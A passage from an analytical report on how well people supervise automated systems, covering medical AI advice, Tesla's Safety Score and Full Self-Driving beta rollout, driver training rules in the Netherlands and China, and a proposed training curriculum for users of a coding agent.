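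The Swedish result is compatible with the British finding that readers overlook cancers the AI misses. The AI missed 35% of the cancers in the British test set, which the researchers had deliberately filled with errors. If the readers' detection rate falls by 32 points on those cancers, they miss about 11 more of every 100 cancers overall. If the AI misses only 10%, the same fall means they miss about three more. Screening then improves if the AI's flags help readers find just four more of the other 90. A good overall result therefore doesn't show that radiologists catch the software's errors, just as Tesla's collision rates don't show how many of the car's errors drivers catch.

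Other products could copy part of this arrangement by having users form a view before they see the advice, but some users will still change a right answer to a wrong one. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, then used a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed, so a student who felt influenced by it could not conclude that it had helped.

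### The FDA's condition of independent review

The US exempts some decision support software from medical device regulation, relying on clinicians to reject wrong advice. To qualify, the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets this requirement.

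The FDA recommends that the vendor identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated it. The software should also point out relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its output, so the mammography systems remain devices. Software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may not have to meet the FDA's requirements, even if it offers only one diagnosis because the others are highly improbable.

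The FDA also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. This is sensible, since a review is useless if it takes longer than the time available to decide. But the guidance leaves open which decisions count as time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

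The trials give less support to the assumption that clinicians who can review advice will catch its errors. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had the full case, their usual references, an average of 12.5 minutes per case and training in evaluating a model's answers, but the planted errors lowered their scores. The trial didn't test the FDA's condition exactly, because a product designed to meet that condition would give more information about how it reached a recommendation.

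Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's advice helps clinicians catch its errors. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, six breast radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made the AI's advice conflict with the evidence. Highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the AI cut this to about 17%. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A plausible explanation can persuade a clinician even when the recommendation is wrong.

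Clinicians also can't review the basis of a recommendation that the software fails to make. The FDA acknowledges that automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared. It still lists drug interaction warnings among the functions that can be exempt, even though this software can miss a dangerous combination.

The FDA uses the condition to decide which products to regulate as devices, and a product can meet it without evidence of how many errors its users catch. The agency says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the basis of the advice. Such a test should include wrong recommendations, because a clinician's agreement with good advice, even after reading the explanation, doesn't show that she can reject bad advice.

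## Choosing early users by their past behaviour

A company that sells to the public can't require its customers to have a professional qualification such as a medical degree, but it often has records of how they behave. In 2021, Tesla used such records to choose many of the customers who got the beta version of Full Self-Driving before its general release. Tesla published the formula it used, so outsiders can work out what the company selected for.

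### From 824 cars to everyone who had paid

California DMV (2021), the state's motor vehicle department, recorded after a call with Tesla in March 2021 that 824 cars were in the beta programme. Of the participants, 753 were employees and 71 were not. Tesla had phoned each of them to explain what the feature could and could not do. It planned to double the group by taking referrals from existing testers and vetting the people they referred with insurance telematics, the driving data that insurers use to set premiums. By early October the group had grown to roughly 2,000, still mostly employees or "diehard owners" (Carscoops, 2021).

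In late September, Tesla gave owners a button to request the beta and a Safety Score that graded their driving from 0 to 100. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, planned to admit about 1,000 owners with perfect scores, wait several days "to see how it goes", and then admit those with scores of 99 and below, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (2021). The first group, who needed a score of 100 over 100 miles, got the software on 11 October. A release on 23 October reached 11,728 cars, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

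During 2022, Tesla lowered the safety score that owners needed to join its Full Self-Driving (FSD) beta. In June, *Tesla Finally Lowers FSD Beta Safety Score Requirement* (Loveday, 2022) relayed reports of owners being admitted with scores of 95, 93 and, in one case, 91, while Musk announced an expansion to 100,000 cars. By mid-September the required score was 80 and more than 160,000 owners had the software (MobileSyrup, 2022). On 24 November, Musk opened the beta to anyone in North America who had bought the option (Reuters, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in North America*, 2022). Tesla also dropped a requirement to have driven 100 miles with Autopilot, ArenaEV (2022) reported, and owners with scores of 62 and 68 posted that they had access.

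For an owner who had paid, the score therefore decided when she got access, and the longest wait was about 14 months.

### The formula

Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* gives the original formula, which the company fitted to 6 billion miles of driving. The car measured five factors each day.

| Factor | What the car measured | Multiplier per unit | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F: forward collision warnings | Warnings per 1,000 miles | 1.014495 | 101.9 |
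| B: hard braking | Time braking above 0.3 g, as a percentage of time braking above 0.1 g | 1.127294 | 7.4 |
| T: aggressive turning | Time turning above 0.4 g, as a percentage of time turning above 0.2 g | 1.019630 | 17.1 |
| U: unsafe following | Time less than one second behind another vehicle, as a percentage of time less than three seconds behind | 1.001444 | 60 |
| D: forced Autopilot disengagement | 1 if the car switched Autopilot off after three ignored warnings, otherwise 0 | 1.317958 | 1 |

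(Braking at 0.3 g takes 6.7 mph off the car's speed in one second. Unsafe following counts only at 50 mph or more.) The factors produce a Predicted Collision Frequency (PCF), the number of collisions to expect per million miles, which Tesla then converts into a score:

PCF = 0.682854 × 1.014495^F × 1.127294^B × 1.019630^T × 1.001444^U × 1.317958^D

Score = 115.382324 − 22.526504 × PCF

For a driver with a clean day, all five factors are zero, so every multiplier is 1 and the PCF is 0.682854. The score is 115.382 − 15.382 = 100.0.

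A second driver drives just as well by hand, but ignores three warnings to pay attention while Autopilot is steering, so the car switches Autopilot off. Her PCF is 0.682854 × 1.317958 = 0.900, and her score for the day is 95.1. The app shows an average of up to 30 days, weighted by mileage. If she scores 100 on each of the other 29 days and drives the same distance every day, she averages 99.8. Owners reported their scores as whole numbers, so hers would probably have appeared as 100, the score required of the first group.

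If the same thing happened every day for a month, she would average 95.1, well above the 80 Tesla required in September 2022, assuming the formula had not changed by then. A driver who never ignored a warning but braked hard often enough to reach the cap would score 78 and have to wait.

### What the score says about supervision

Tesla built the score to predict collisions from the way people drive by hand. Apart from forced disengagements, it excluded everything that happened while Autopilot was steering and for three seconds afterwards. This avoided penalising drivers who braked hard to correct the car, but it also meant the score did not measure whether they caught Autopilot's errors.

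The only sign of poor supervision that counted was an extreme one, a forced disengagement. The IIHS volunteers who learned to silence reminders by nudging the steering wheel would never have triggered one, and neither would someone who had never used Autopilot.

Autopilot could even raise the score. Suppose a driver gets one collision warning in 20 miles of driving by hand, a rate of 50 per 1,000 miles, and scores 84 for the day. If she also drives 80 miles with Autopilot on, the original formula includes those miles, so her rate falls to 10 per 1,000 and her score rises to 98. Tesla later changed the calculation to count only miles without Autopilot.

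The current version separates manual driving from driving with the system more than before. According to Tesla's *Safety Score*, the basic score covers manual driving, and a second figure, "Safety Score with FSD (Supervised)", gives every mile with the system engaged a score of 100. An owner who scores 60 when driving manually and uses the system for 95% of her miles, the share TechSpot reports for some owners, gets 98 on the second figure. Tesla now uses the score mainly for feedback and insurance. Giving those miles a score of 100 may be reasonable for pricing insurance if cars using the system crash less, but it would make the score worthless as a measure of how well someone supervises, because the people who use the system most get the most credit.

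### Tesla's claim of 30% fewer collisions

In October 2021, Tesla's finance chief, Zachary Kirkhorn, told investors that customers using the Safety Score were 30% less likely to have a collision than those who were not. About 150,000 cars were using it by then (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Says Safety Score Users Are 30% Less Likely To Crash*).

Owners chose whether to use the score, and careful drivers had more reason to use it because they could expect to score well. This alone could produce the result. Suppose careful drivers have one collision per million miles and careless drivers have three. If 80% of score users are careful, score users average 1.4 collisions per million miles. If half of the other owners are careful, those owners average 2.0. The score users would then have 30% fewer collisions even if the score changed nobody's driving.

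Some of the reduction may still be real. CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) suggested that people trying to score well were leaving more room and scanning the road better. But that improvement might last only until the driver gets the beta. The score covered 30 days, and Vice pointed out that the insurer Progressive tracks drivers for at least six months before it trusts the result. Kirkhorn also compared score users with everyone else. Tesla would have to compare owners who scored 100 with owners who scored 80 to find out whether the score identifies safer drivers. It would have to compare them while the system was driving to find out whether the score identifies better supervisors.

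### Drivers who played to the score

Owners soon learned what raised their scores. Vice quoted one who was "not braking for the cyclist who crossed against the red" and took extra laps round the block before going home. Others discussed rolling through stop signs and accelerating through yellow lights, according to autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving*. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, had found that letting the car slow itself to a halt from 25 mph was enough to reach the 0.3 g that counted as hard braking. InsideEVs described a filmed drive in which the driver could speed, ignore red lights and leave the turn signal off without penalty to the score.

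*Enduring the Tesla Safety Score experience* (Braren, 2021) describes a more ordinary case. Braren, an owner who wanted the beta, took corners very slowly, tried to stop without touching the brake pedal, and watched the mirrors for drivers who might cut in. Some of this is good driving, but Braren thought the slow corners might slightly raise the risk of being hit from behind, and refused to take them slowly when someone was close behind. Braren reached a score of 99 on 22 October and had the beta a week later.

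These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how many owners did anything dangerous. Tesla fixed several of the faults in later versions, which penalise speeding and ignore braking for yellow lights that the car detects. Still, when a score decides who gets something valuable, some people will learn to score well without having the quality the score is meant to indicate.

### The case for selecting careful drivers

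CleanTechnica (2021) defended Tesla's approach, arguing that the first users should be attentive, ready to drive defensively, and not routinely in the hardest traffic. A person who habitually leaves room and looks ahead may well do the same when the car is driving.

Tesla's own formula offers a little support. It multiplies the predicted collision frequency by 1.32 after a forced disengagement, which implies that drivers who ignored the warnings had more collisions than others who drove similarly by hand. Poor supervision and risky driving may therefore be somewhat correlated. But Tesla doesn't say whether Autopilot was on in those collisions, and a correlation wouldn't be enough to show that a high score predicts a high catch rate.

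Another argument for the score is that a staged release limits the damage. Suppose the beta makes one dangerous error per 100,000 miles that its driver fails to catch, and each car drives 1,000 miles a month. A fleet of 1,000 cars would then have ten such errors a month, and a fleet of 100,000 would have 1,000. Staging helped with the release of 23 October 2021, which caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. By the next day customers were complaining, and Tesla was cancelling the update or disabling the faulty functions. Tesla released a fix on 25 October, after 39 reports and no known crashes.

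However, the small number of cars limited the damage, and 1,000 owners chosen at random would have limited it just as well. A company should therefore credit the screen only with how much better the chosen users do than a random group of the same size.

Early users also help only with errors they notice and report. A car that brakes by itself and sounds a chime is hard to miss. But since October 2020, the beta had also included a "rolling stop" function that let the car pass some stop signs without stopping fully. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) records that the company decided to disable the function only in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. Some testers may also have been unwilling to criticise the product in public. In October 2021, NHTSA responded to reports that non-disclosure agreements stopped beta testers from sharing negative information by telling Tesla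 that any agreement discouraging them from reporting safety concerns to the agency was unacceptable.

### Screening by skill

The obvious alternative to a behaviour score is to choose users by their skill at the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to rate each user's expertise at the particular task. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, sessions with novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions with intermediate or better users.

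Verified success means that the user got what she wanted, with hard evidence such as passing tests. A user can achieve it without catching the agent's errors, since code with a silent error also passes its tests. The model also based its expertise rating partly on whether the user corrected the agent, so the study may to some extent have counted catching errors as expertise and then found that experts do better.

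Its pattern is still useful for setting a threshold. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a company that admitted only experts would lose many capable users and gain little. Among the programmers who looked for silent errors, results improved more steadily with skill, though the groups were small. In Anthropic's data, job titles predicted success much less well than expertise did. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. An accountant who knows how the books should balance may supervise a bookkeeping script better than a programmer who doesn't. Because expertise varies by task, a company can't screen a user once for everything she might later ask an agent to do.

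### Tests of the skill itself

A company could instead plant errors in a short trial and admit the people who catch them. This comes closest to the real job, but it takes a fair number of errors to separate strong overseers from weak ones. Suppose strong overseers catch 80% of errors and weak ones catch 40%. If the trial has three errors and applicants must catch at least two, 90% of strong overseers pass, but so do 35% of weak ones. If it has ten errors and applicants must catch at least seven, 88% of strong overseers pass, but only 5% of weak ones do.

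The study of silent errors by Dissanayake and colleagues illustrates how little one or two errors reveal about a person. Of the 35 programmers with usable results on both of their silent errors, 16 caught one and missed the other. About 18 would be expected to do so if catching one error were unrelated to catching the other. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate link, but a company that judged applicants on a single planted error would mostly be choosing them by luck.

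A short test also shows people at their best, because they know they are being tested, there are many errors to catch, and they haven't had time to get bored. A vigilance test, in which someone watches for a rare signal and misses are counted over time, can show the effect of boredom if it is long enough. Ten minutes would be too short, since Bainbridge puts the limit on sustained watching at half an hour and Anthropic's paid testers caught less late in their sessions. Even a good result would show only that someone keeps looking, not that they would intervene, and many drivers fail because they wait for the car to act.

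Questions about trust in the system are meant to detect that failure. Rejecting the test-track drivers who reported high trust would have excluded all 21 who hit the obstacle, along with 25 who coped well. But those drivers answered only after the event, and Russell and colleagues, who set expectations beforehand, found no measurable effect on response times. Applicants who want the product would also soon learn to say that they don't trust it.

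Past use of a similar product is easier to measure and harder to fake, but the amount of use is a poor guide to how well someone will oversee an agent. Programmers who often delegated to AI caught no more silent errors than others, and some of the IIHS volunteers paid less attention over the weeks. Tesla's requirement of 100 Autopilot miles therefore looks like a weak screen, though it did ensure some familiarity.

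How people have used the product is more promising. Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports said that Tesla "should focus on whether the driver is paying attention", as autoevolution reported. Tesla could have looked at how quickly applicants answered Autopilot's warnings, where they looked between warnings, and what they did when the car made a mistake. It already collected some of this data. In the March 2021 call, it told California's regulators that it tracked when the beta failed or switched off, and labelled the video. A maker of agents could similarly check whether users spend longer on prompts that propose something risky. These measures would need testing against planted errors before anyone relied on them.

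### How a company can misjudge its own screen

A company that studies only the users it admitted might wrongly conclude that its screening score is useless. Suppose the true catch rate rises by one percentage point for each point of the Safety Score, from 42% among drivers who score 80 to 62% among those who score 100. The score would then be a useful screen. But if the company admits only people who score 99 or 100, it can compare only catch rates of 61% and 62%. With one planted error per person, it would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, compared with about 100 in each group for scores of 80 and 100.

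Statisticians call this range restriction. The remedy is to observe some people who would have failed the screen, for instance by giving every applicant the same simulator test before deciding whom to admit, or by admitting a small random sample of low scorers under closer supervision. Tesla had an unusual opportunity to make this comparison in late 2022, when drivers with scores of 62 and 100 were using the same software, but it has not published any comparison of how they supervised it.

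False exclusion, which means refusing people who would have been good overseers, is even easier to overlook because those people never get the chance to show their ability. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 300 are strong overseers who catch 80% of errors and 700 are weak ones who catch 40%. One possible screen is only loosely related to supervision and admits 60% of the strong overseers and 30% of the weak ones. The other is the test with ten planted errors described above.

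| | No screen | Loosely related score | Ten planted errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong overseers admitted | 300 | 180 | 264 |
| Weak overseers admitted | 700 | 210 | 38 |
| Strong overseers refused | 0 | 120 | 36 |
| Catch rate of admitted users | 52% | 58% | 75% |

Screening by the loosely related score raises the catch rate by six percentage points but excludes 120 strong overseers, and more than half of the people it admits are still weak. Screening with planted errors works much better, provided that people supervise as well in daily use as they did in the test. Neither screen can raise the catch rate above 80%, because no applicant in this group exceeds that rate.

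In January 2022, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that a car the agency owned still had no access to FSD Beta, despite a score of 99 after more than 700 miles, including 100 over the latest 107 miles. Musk did not reply until August, after the letter appeared on social media, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After Old Request Surfaces* (2022). Braren had received access with the same score three months before the agency wrote.

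### Enthusiasts, city drivers and people who had already paid

A driver in heavy traffic gets more collision warnings and has to brake hard more often than an equally careful driver on empty roads. Braren expected trips to Boston and Manhattan to make a higher score unlikely. Later versions of the score, which Tesla uses for insurance, also deduct points for driving between 11 pm and 4 am, and so penalize people who work nights.

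Starting on easier roads makes sense for safety, but the company learns little about the places where later customers will drive. If the first 1,000 users rarely meet double-parked vans and cyclists, their good record is weak evidence of how the system and its drivers will perform in Manhattan. A company can reduce this problem by reserving early-user slots for drivers from each kind of area and comparing drivers only with others from the same kind of area.

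Some Tesla owners had paid up to $10,000 for the option before they knew they would have to qualify for it. Refusing them was awkward for Tesla too, since each had paid for something she couldn't use. A company that plans to screen users should tell them before taking their money, and offer refunds to those who fail. Otherwise it will be under constant pressure to loosen its requirements, regardless of the evidence about safety.

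The owners who persisted were keen enough to ask for the beta, change how they drove and, often, wait for weeks. Keenness has advantages. Braren, for example, had tested software for three decades and was used to reporting flaws. But keen customers may trust the product too much. Tesla's earlier plan to recruit through referrals would probably have made this worse, since enthusiasts tend to know other enthusiasts. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s FSD Safety Score Is Finding Out Who Will Tolerate FSD* (2021) suggested that the score really selected people who would put up with a slow, cautious car. Such people might have a lower false-alarm rate, because they would be less likely to interrupt the system out of impatience, but they wouldn't necessarily catch more of its errors.

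### Marketing to drivers in their eighties and nineties

Now that anyone with a licence can buy Full Self-Driving, Tesla's advertising influences who supervises it. In July 2026 the company posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old in San Diego who uses the system to visit family and run errands. In March it had used the words "FSD Supervised can give you back your freedom" to promote a video of an 87-year-old woman trying the system in a Cybertruck. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, presented these posts alongside Tesla's warning that the features can't replace an attentive driver.

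*Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* (Stinson, 2026) quotes Brian White, a trial lawyer, who argued that slower reactions, poor eyesight or memory problems would make someone "a poor backup for the software". White handles injury claims and so has an interest, but his argument is sound as far as it goes. The article also cites a University of Iowa study, which found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals and in crashes involving right turns. Running red lights is one of the errors NHTSA is investigating in Full Self-Driving, and catching it takes a quick response. However, the Iowa drivers were driving by hand, so the study doesn't measure how well older people supervise. Raw crash counts, such as the hundreds of accidents with the system engaged that the article mentions, don't measure this either.

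Whether the system makes an older driver safer depends on what she would do without it. To use invented figures, suppose she has two collisions per million miles when she drives herself, and the system makes four dangerous errors per million miles, each of which causes a collision unless she catches it. If she catches 60% of them, she has 1.6 collisions, so she is somewhat safer with the system. If she catches fewer than half, she is safer driving herself. If she would otherwise have stopped driving, all 1.6 collisions are additional, and she and the people around her bear that risk so that she can keep her independence. Any company that advertises the system to older drivers ought to know the real figures.

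A supervised drive on a closed course, with a few staged errors, would show whether an applicant steps in on time. Refusing everyone over a certain age would be cruder, since some 87-year-olds react faster than some 50-year-olds. The drive would also screen out some younger drivers whose ability nobody now questions.

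## Training users before they get access

Screening can only select applicants for abilities they already have. Training may add to those abilities, and it suits a company that doesn't want to turn away paying customers. How much it adds depends on which of four things the user lacks.

| What the user needs | Example for a driver | Example for a user of a coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts about the system | The driver is responsible, and braking overrides the system | Reading a file needs no permission, but deleting one does |
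| Its typical errors | The car may set off while the light is still red | A vague request to tidy up may lead to a force-push |
| The skill of checking | Judging early enough that the car is not going to brake | Choosing an input that would expose a missing requirement |
| The habit of checking | Still watching after 10,000 uneventful miles | Still reading the fiftieth prompt of the day |

A tutorial can teach users the facts and describe typical errors, and a quiz can check that they remember both. To practise checking, users also need errors to catch, whether in a simulator, on a closed course or among the prompts of a practice project. The habit of checking is harder to teach than the facts or the skill, because people stop checking during uneventful weeks, long after an hour's training has ended. The National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach*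 (2025), a US report on driver education, likewise distinguishes the knowledge, skills and behaviours that drivers need to use these systems.

### The Dutch tutorial and its two questions

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for the country's roads on 10 April 2026. Drivers must complete a tutorial and a quiz before they first switch it on, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026).

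Tesla's tutorial for FSD (Supervised) explains the buttons and how to tell whether the system is on, as Stumpf reports in *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe*. Tesla North's *First Tesla FSD Rollout in Netherlands Requires Mandatory Safety Quiz* also mentions a long educational video. The quiz that drivers must pass to enable the system has two questions. In one, the driver selects the image in which the system is active. The other is "Are you responsible for safe vehicle operation while FSD (Supervised) is active?"

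Both questions address real misunderstandings. Some Autopilot drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, and a driver who can read the display is more likely to notice. Some drivers who crashed in poor visibility may not have known they had to step in.

As a test, though, the quiz is very easy. If the first question offers four images, someone who guesses both answers has a one in eight chance of passing, or about one in three with three attempts. Few people will need to guess, since the word "Supervised" gives away the second answer.

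A harder quiz on the same facts wouldn't help much either. The drivers in the Volvo experiments had heard about their duty and the car's limits, and 21 of the 76 still hit the obstacle. The quiz also has no questions about the car's errors. It could include some on what the car might do after stopping at a red light, or in fog. A right answer would show that the driver had heard of the error, but not that she would catch it.

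Stumpf writes that the tutorial and quiz help Tesla meet the UN rules for driver-assist systems. Those rules require manufacturers to inform drivers but not to test them. Paragraph 5.6 of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the manufacturer to provide "clear and easily accessible information" free of charge, in addition to the user manual. The information must be "understandable by a non-technical audience" and cover, among other things, the driver's responsibilities, the system's limits, how to override it, and how the car behaves when it exceeds those limits.

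The regulation separately lists conditions for activating the system, such as a fastened driver's seat belt and working driver monitoring. Training isn't on the list, although manufacturers may add their own conditions. The introduction to the regulation acknowledges that neither the rules nor the approval authority can guarantee "that these materials are appropriately reviewed and understood by the driver". Tesla's quiz provides slightly more assurance, because it shows that someone in the car, though not necessarily the driver, selected the right answers.

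Drivers also need to learn about the software in their own car. RDW warns that the American and European versions of Full Self-Driving are not comparable, so a Dutch owner who has watched hours of American videos may expect the wrong errors. The permitted features are changing too. In January 2026, UN delegates endorsed rules that allow a car to overtake without asking the driver to confirm, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). A driver who learned to check the manoeuvres she had confirmed would then have to watch for ones the car starts without asking her.

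### China's draft rule on driver training

China has moved closer to making training a condition of use. In February 2025, two government agencies issued a notice on cars with driver assistance, according to the law firm CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. The attached guide, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, tells manufacturers to explain the driver's responsibility, the system's limits and what to do in an emergency, and to write training materials that ordinary users can easily follow.

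A draft national standard followed in September. Under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), a system that follows a navigation route could activate only after confirming that the driver had completed training and had read and understood the instructions. When first activated after the car was started, it would also have to remind the driver to keep performing their part of the driving. Because the training clause refers to the driver rather than the owner, each person who drives a shared car would need to be trained.

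The final standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and includes rules on user instructions and training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* also mentions the training requirement, but not whether the system must stay locked until the driver has completed it. If the final standard kept the lock, it will affect a huge number of people, since 70% of new Chinese passenger cars have driver assistance, according to Gasgoo. The lock's value will depend on how manufacturers confirm that a driver has understood the training. A tick box would be the cheapest way, but it would show even less about the driver's understanding than Tesla's two questions.

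Makers of AI agents do not appear to require anything comparable. For instance, a customer can start using Dots without reading OpenAI's advice on reviewing the agent's work.

### What professional test drivers learn

People who supervise prototype self-driving cars for a living get far more preparation. SAE, the standards body that defined the levels of driving automation, also publishes guidance on training these supervisors, J3018 (2020). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, set out a detailed training programme in its voluntary best practice, AVSC (2019).

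AVSC recommends choosing people who have held a licence for at least three years, have had no serious traffic violations in the past three years, and pass a driving assessment, a drug test and a background check. Interviewers also look for people who are interested in new technology but not "naively confident" in it, and who expect it to fail. Screening for this attitude is sensible, given the link between trust and crashes in the Volvo experiments.

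Trainees begin with classroom lessons and manual driving on a closed course. They have to pass a written exam and a driving test before they start on the automation. They then study the weaknesses of each sensor and return to the closed course, first for scenarios in which the instructors know how the car will behave, then for situations it cannot handle. Instructors also introduce faults and give frequent surprise attention tests. After another written test and driving assessment, trainees supervise the car on public roads alongside experienced staff. AVSC says nobody should introduce faults on public roads.

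AVSC gives no total number of training hours. Jalopnik's *Here's What You Have To Do To Get Behind The Wheel* reports that Uber's programme from about 2017 took 76 hours: 33.5 on a closed course and 7.5 in a classroom, followed by 35 on public roads. Trainees practised with errors from the first day, and anyone below a set score at the end of the first week had to leave.

AVSC relies on working conditions as well as training to maintain the habit of checking. Test drivers may not use their phones, they take a 15-minute break every two hours, and a second person rides along in early testing. Even a trained driver can lapse, as in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was distracted by a phone. Uber may have changed its programme by then, but no course could have helped a driver who was not looking at the road.

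No company will give its customers 76 hours of training. Training one driver for each of the nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with access to Full Self-Driving would take three million hours in total, compared with 20,000 for half-hour sessions. Customers may also need less training, because they supervise a more finished product than a prototype, and AVSC explicitly excludes Level 2 systems from its guidance. But AVSC points out that vigilance becomes harder as failures become rarer, so a better product doesn't justify dropping the practice with errors. A simulator would make half an hour of this practice affordable, and AVSC accepts simulators for dangerous scenarios, although they can't fully reproduce the feel of driving.

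### Meeting errors and hearing about them

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process using software that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the software miss a fault, while the others were only told that it might fail.

The participants who had experienced misses relied less on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors (failing to act because the software gives no alarm). But they checked the software's diagnoses no more than the other participants did, and they made about as many commission errors (acting on wrong advice).

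This suggests that practice with one kind of error does not prepare people for another. For example, a developer who has learned to look for requirements the agent left out may still approve a harmful command. Training should therefore include every kind of error that the company expects the user to catch. However, the experiment had only about 12 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only very large effects and may have missed a smaller reduction in commission errors.

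*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey later co-wrote, is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, even among experts, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The two results are compatible because training can reduce errors without preventing them all. Simple practice with a reliable system also mostly shows people that it works, which does little to teach them to check it.

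Recent studies of teaching people about AI don't show how much training helps. The trial in Pakistan of physicians given AI training and the study of programmers who improved after feedback both lacked an untrained comparison group, and neither shows what users will still be doing three months after a course.

A company with many customers could test fairly cheaply whether training helps users refuse dangerous commands. It could randomly give half of its new users the training, then show each user one harmless copy of a dangerous command. Among Anthropic's paid testers, the refusal rate was about 14%. If untrained users refuse at that rate and training doubles it, the company would need only about 140 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Testing other users from both groups three months later would show how much of the gain remained.

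### A curriculum for a coding agent

The National Academies' guide *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) advises trainers to turn a general idea into specific objectives, materials and a plan. The guide is about driving, but its approach suits other products too. The curriculum below is for a coding agent that asks permission before it changes anything and also has an automated check.

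Such a company should focus its training on the errors that its automated check misses, because only the user can stop those. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. If training enabled users to refuse half of the 116, 58 commands would get through instead of 110. Such misses mostly concern what the user authorised, so many of the practice cases should too, as the force-push example does.

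The whole course takes about an hour and a half.

| Part | Design | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lesson (10 minutes) | What runs without a prompt, how to stop the agent and undo its work, and five real errors from the incident log | Weak: drivers who had heard about their car's limits still crashed |
| Practice with prompts (20 minutes) | A small coding job with 40 prompts, eight of them harmful in different ways | Bahner and colleagues: meeting errors worked better than hearing about them, but only for the kind of error people had met |
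| Practice with finished code (30 minutes) | Three programs, two with silent errors; the user writes a test for each requirement that the supplied tests omit | Programmers mostly missed silent errors because they never ran a test that could expose them; nobody has tried this exercise |
| Feedback | After each practice case, the error and a check that would have exposed it | Programmers improved after feedback, but there was no comparison group |
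| Final test (30 minutes) | 100 prompts during another coding job, ten of them harmful, half of those after the fiftieth prompt | Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session |
| Pass mark | At least seven of the ten harmful prompts refused, and at most nine of the 90 harmless ones | Arithmetic only |
| Refresher | After three months, and after any update that changes what the agent can do | AVSC recommends retesting test drivers on the current system; the three months are a guess |

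To pass, users must refuse at least seven harmful prompts and stay within a limit on wrongly refused harmless ones, so nobody can pass by refusing everything. As calculated for the screening test, 88% of users who catch 80% of errors would refuse at least seven harmful prompts, compared with 5% of users who catch 40%. Someone who wrongly refuses 5% of harmless prompts would stay within the limit 99% of the time, compared with 1% of the time for someone who wrongly refuses 20%.

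Repeated attempts weaken the test. A user who catches only 40% of errors has a 25% chance of refusing at least seven harmful prompts, by luck, in at least one of five tries. The company should require more practice after each failure and use new prompts each time so that people don't just learn the answers.

Silent errors do not count towards the pass mark because testing them takes too long. Programmers who recognised one spent nearly 11 minutes on the task, so a test with ten such tasks would last almost two hours. The company has to either accept that it knows less about how well users recognise silent errors, or offer a longer test to users who want the agent to work on something critical, such as a payment system.

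Customers who have paid for a coding agent may resent an hour and a half of lessons. The company could let them start right away with an agent that can read files and propose changes but cannot delete anything or reach a live database. Passing the test would unlock the agent's other abilities. Customers who fail would still have a useful product, so the company would be under less pressure to lower the pass mark.

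Even users who pass the test will probably do worse in daily work, where harmful prompts are far rarer. A user who refuses seven of ten harmful prompts in the test might refuse two of ten a month later. The three-month interval before a refresher is a guess, but the company can measure how quickly the catch rate falls by retesting randomly chosen groups after one, three and six months, then schedule the refresher before it falls too far. If the rate has already fallen sharply after one month, more frequent courses probably aren't worth the customers' time, and the company should restrict what the agent can do instead.

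## Monitoring users after they get access

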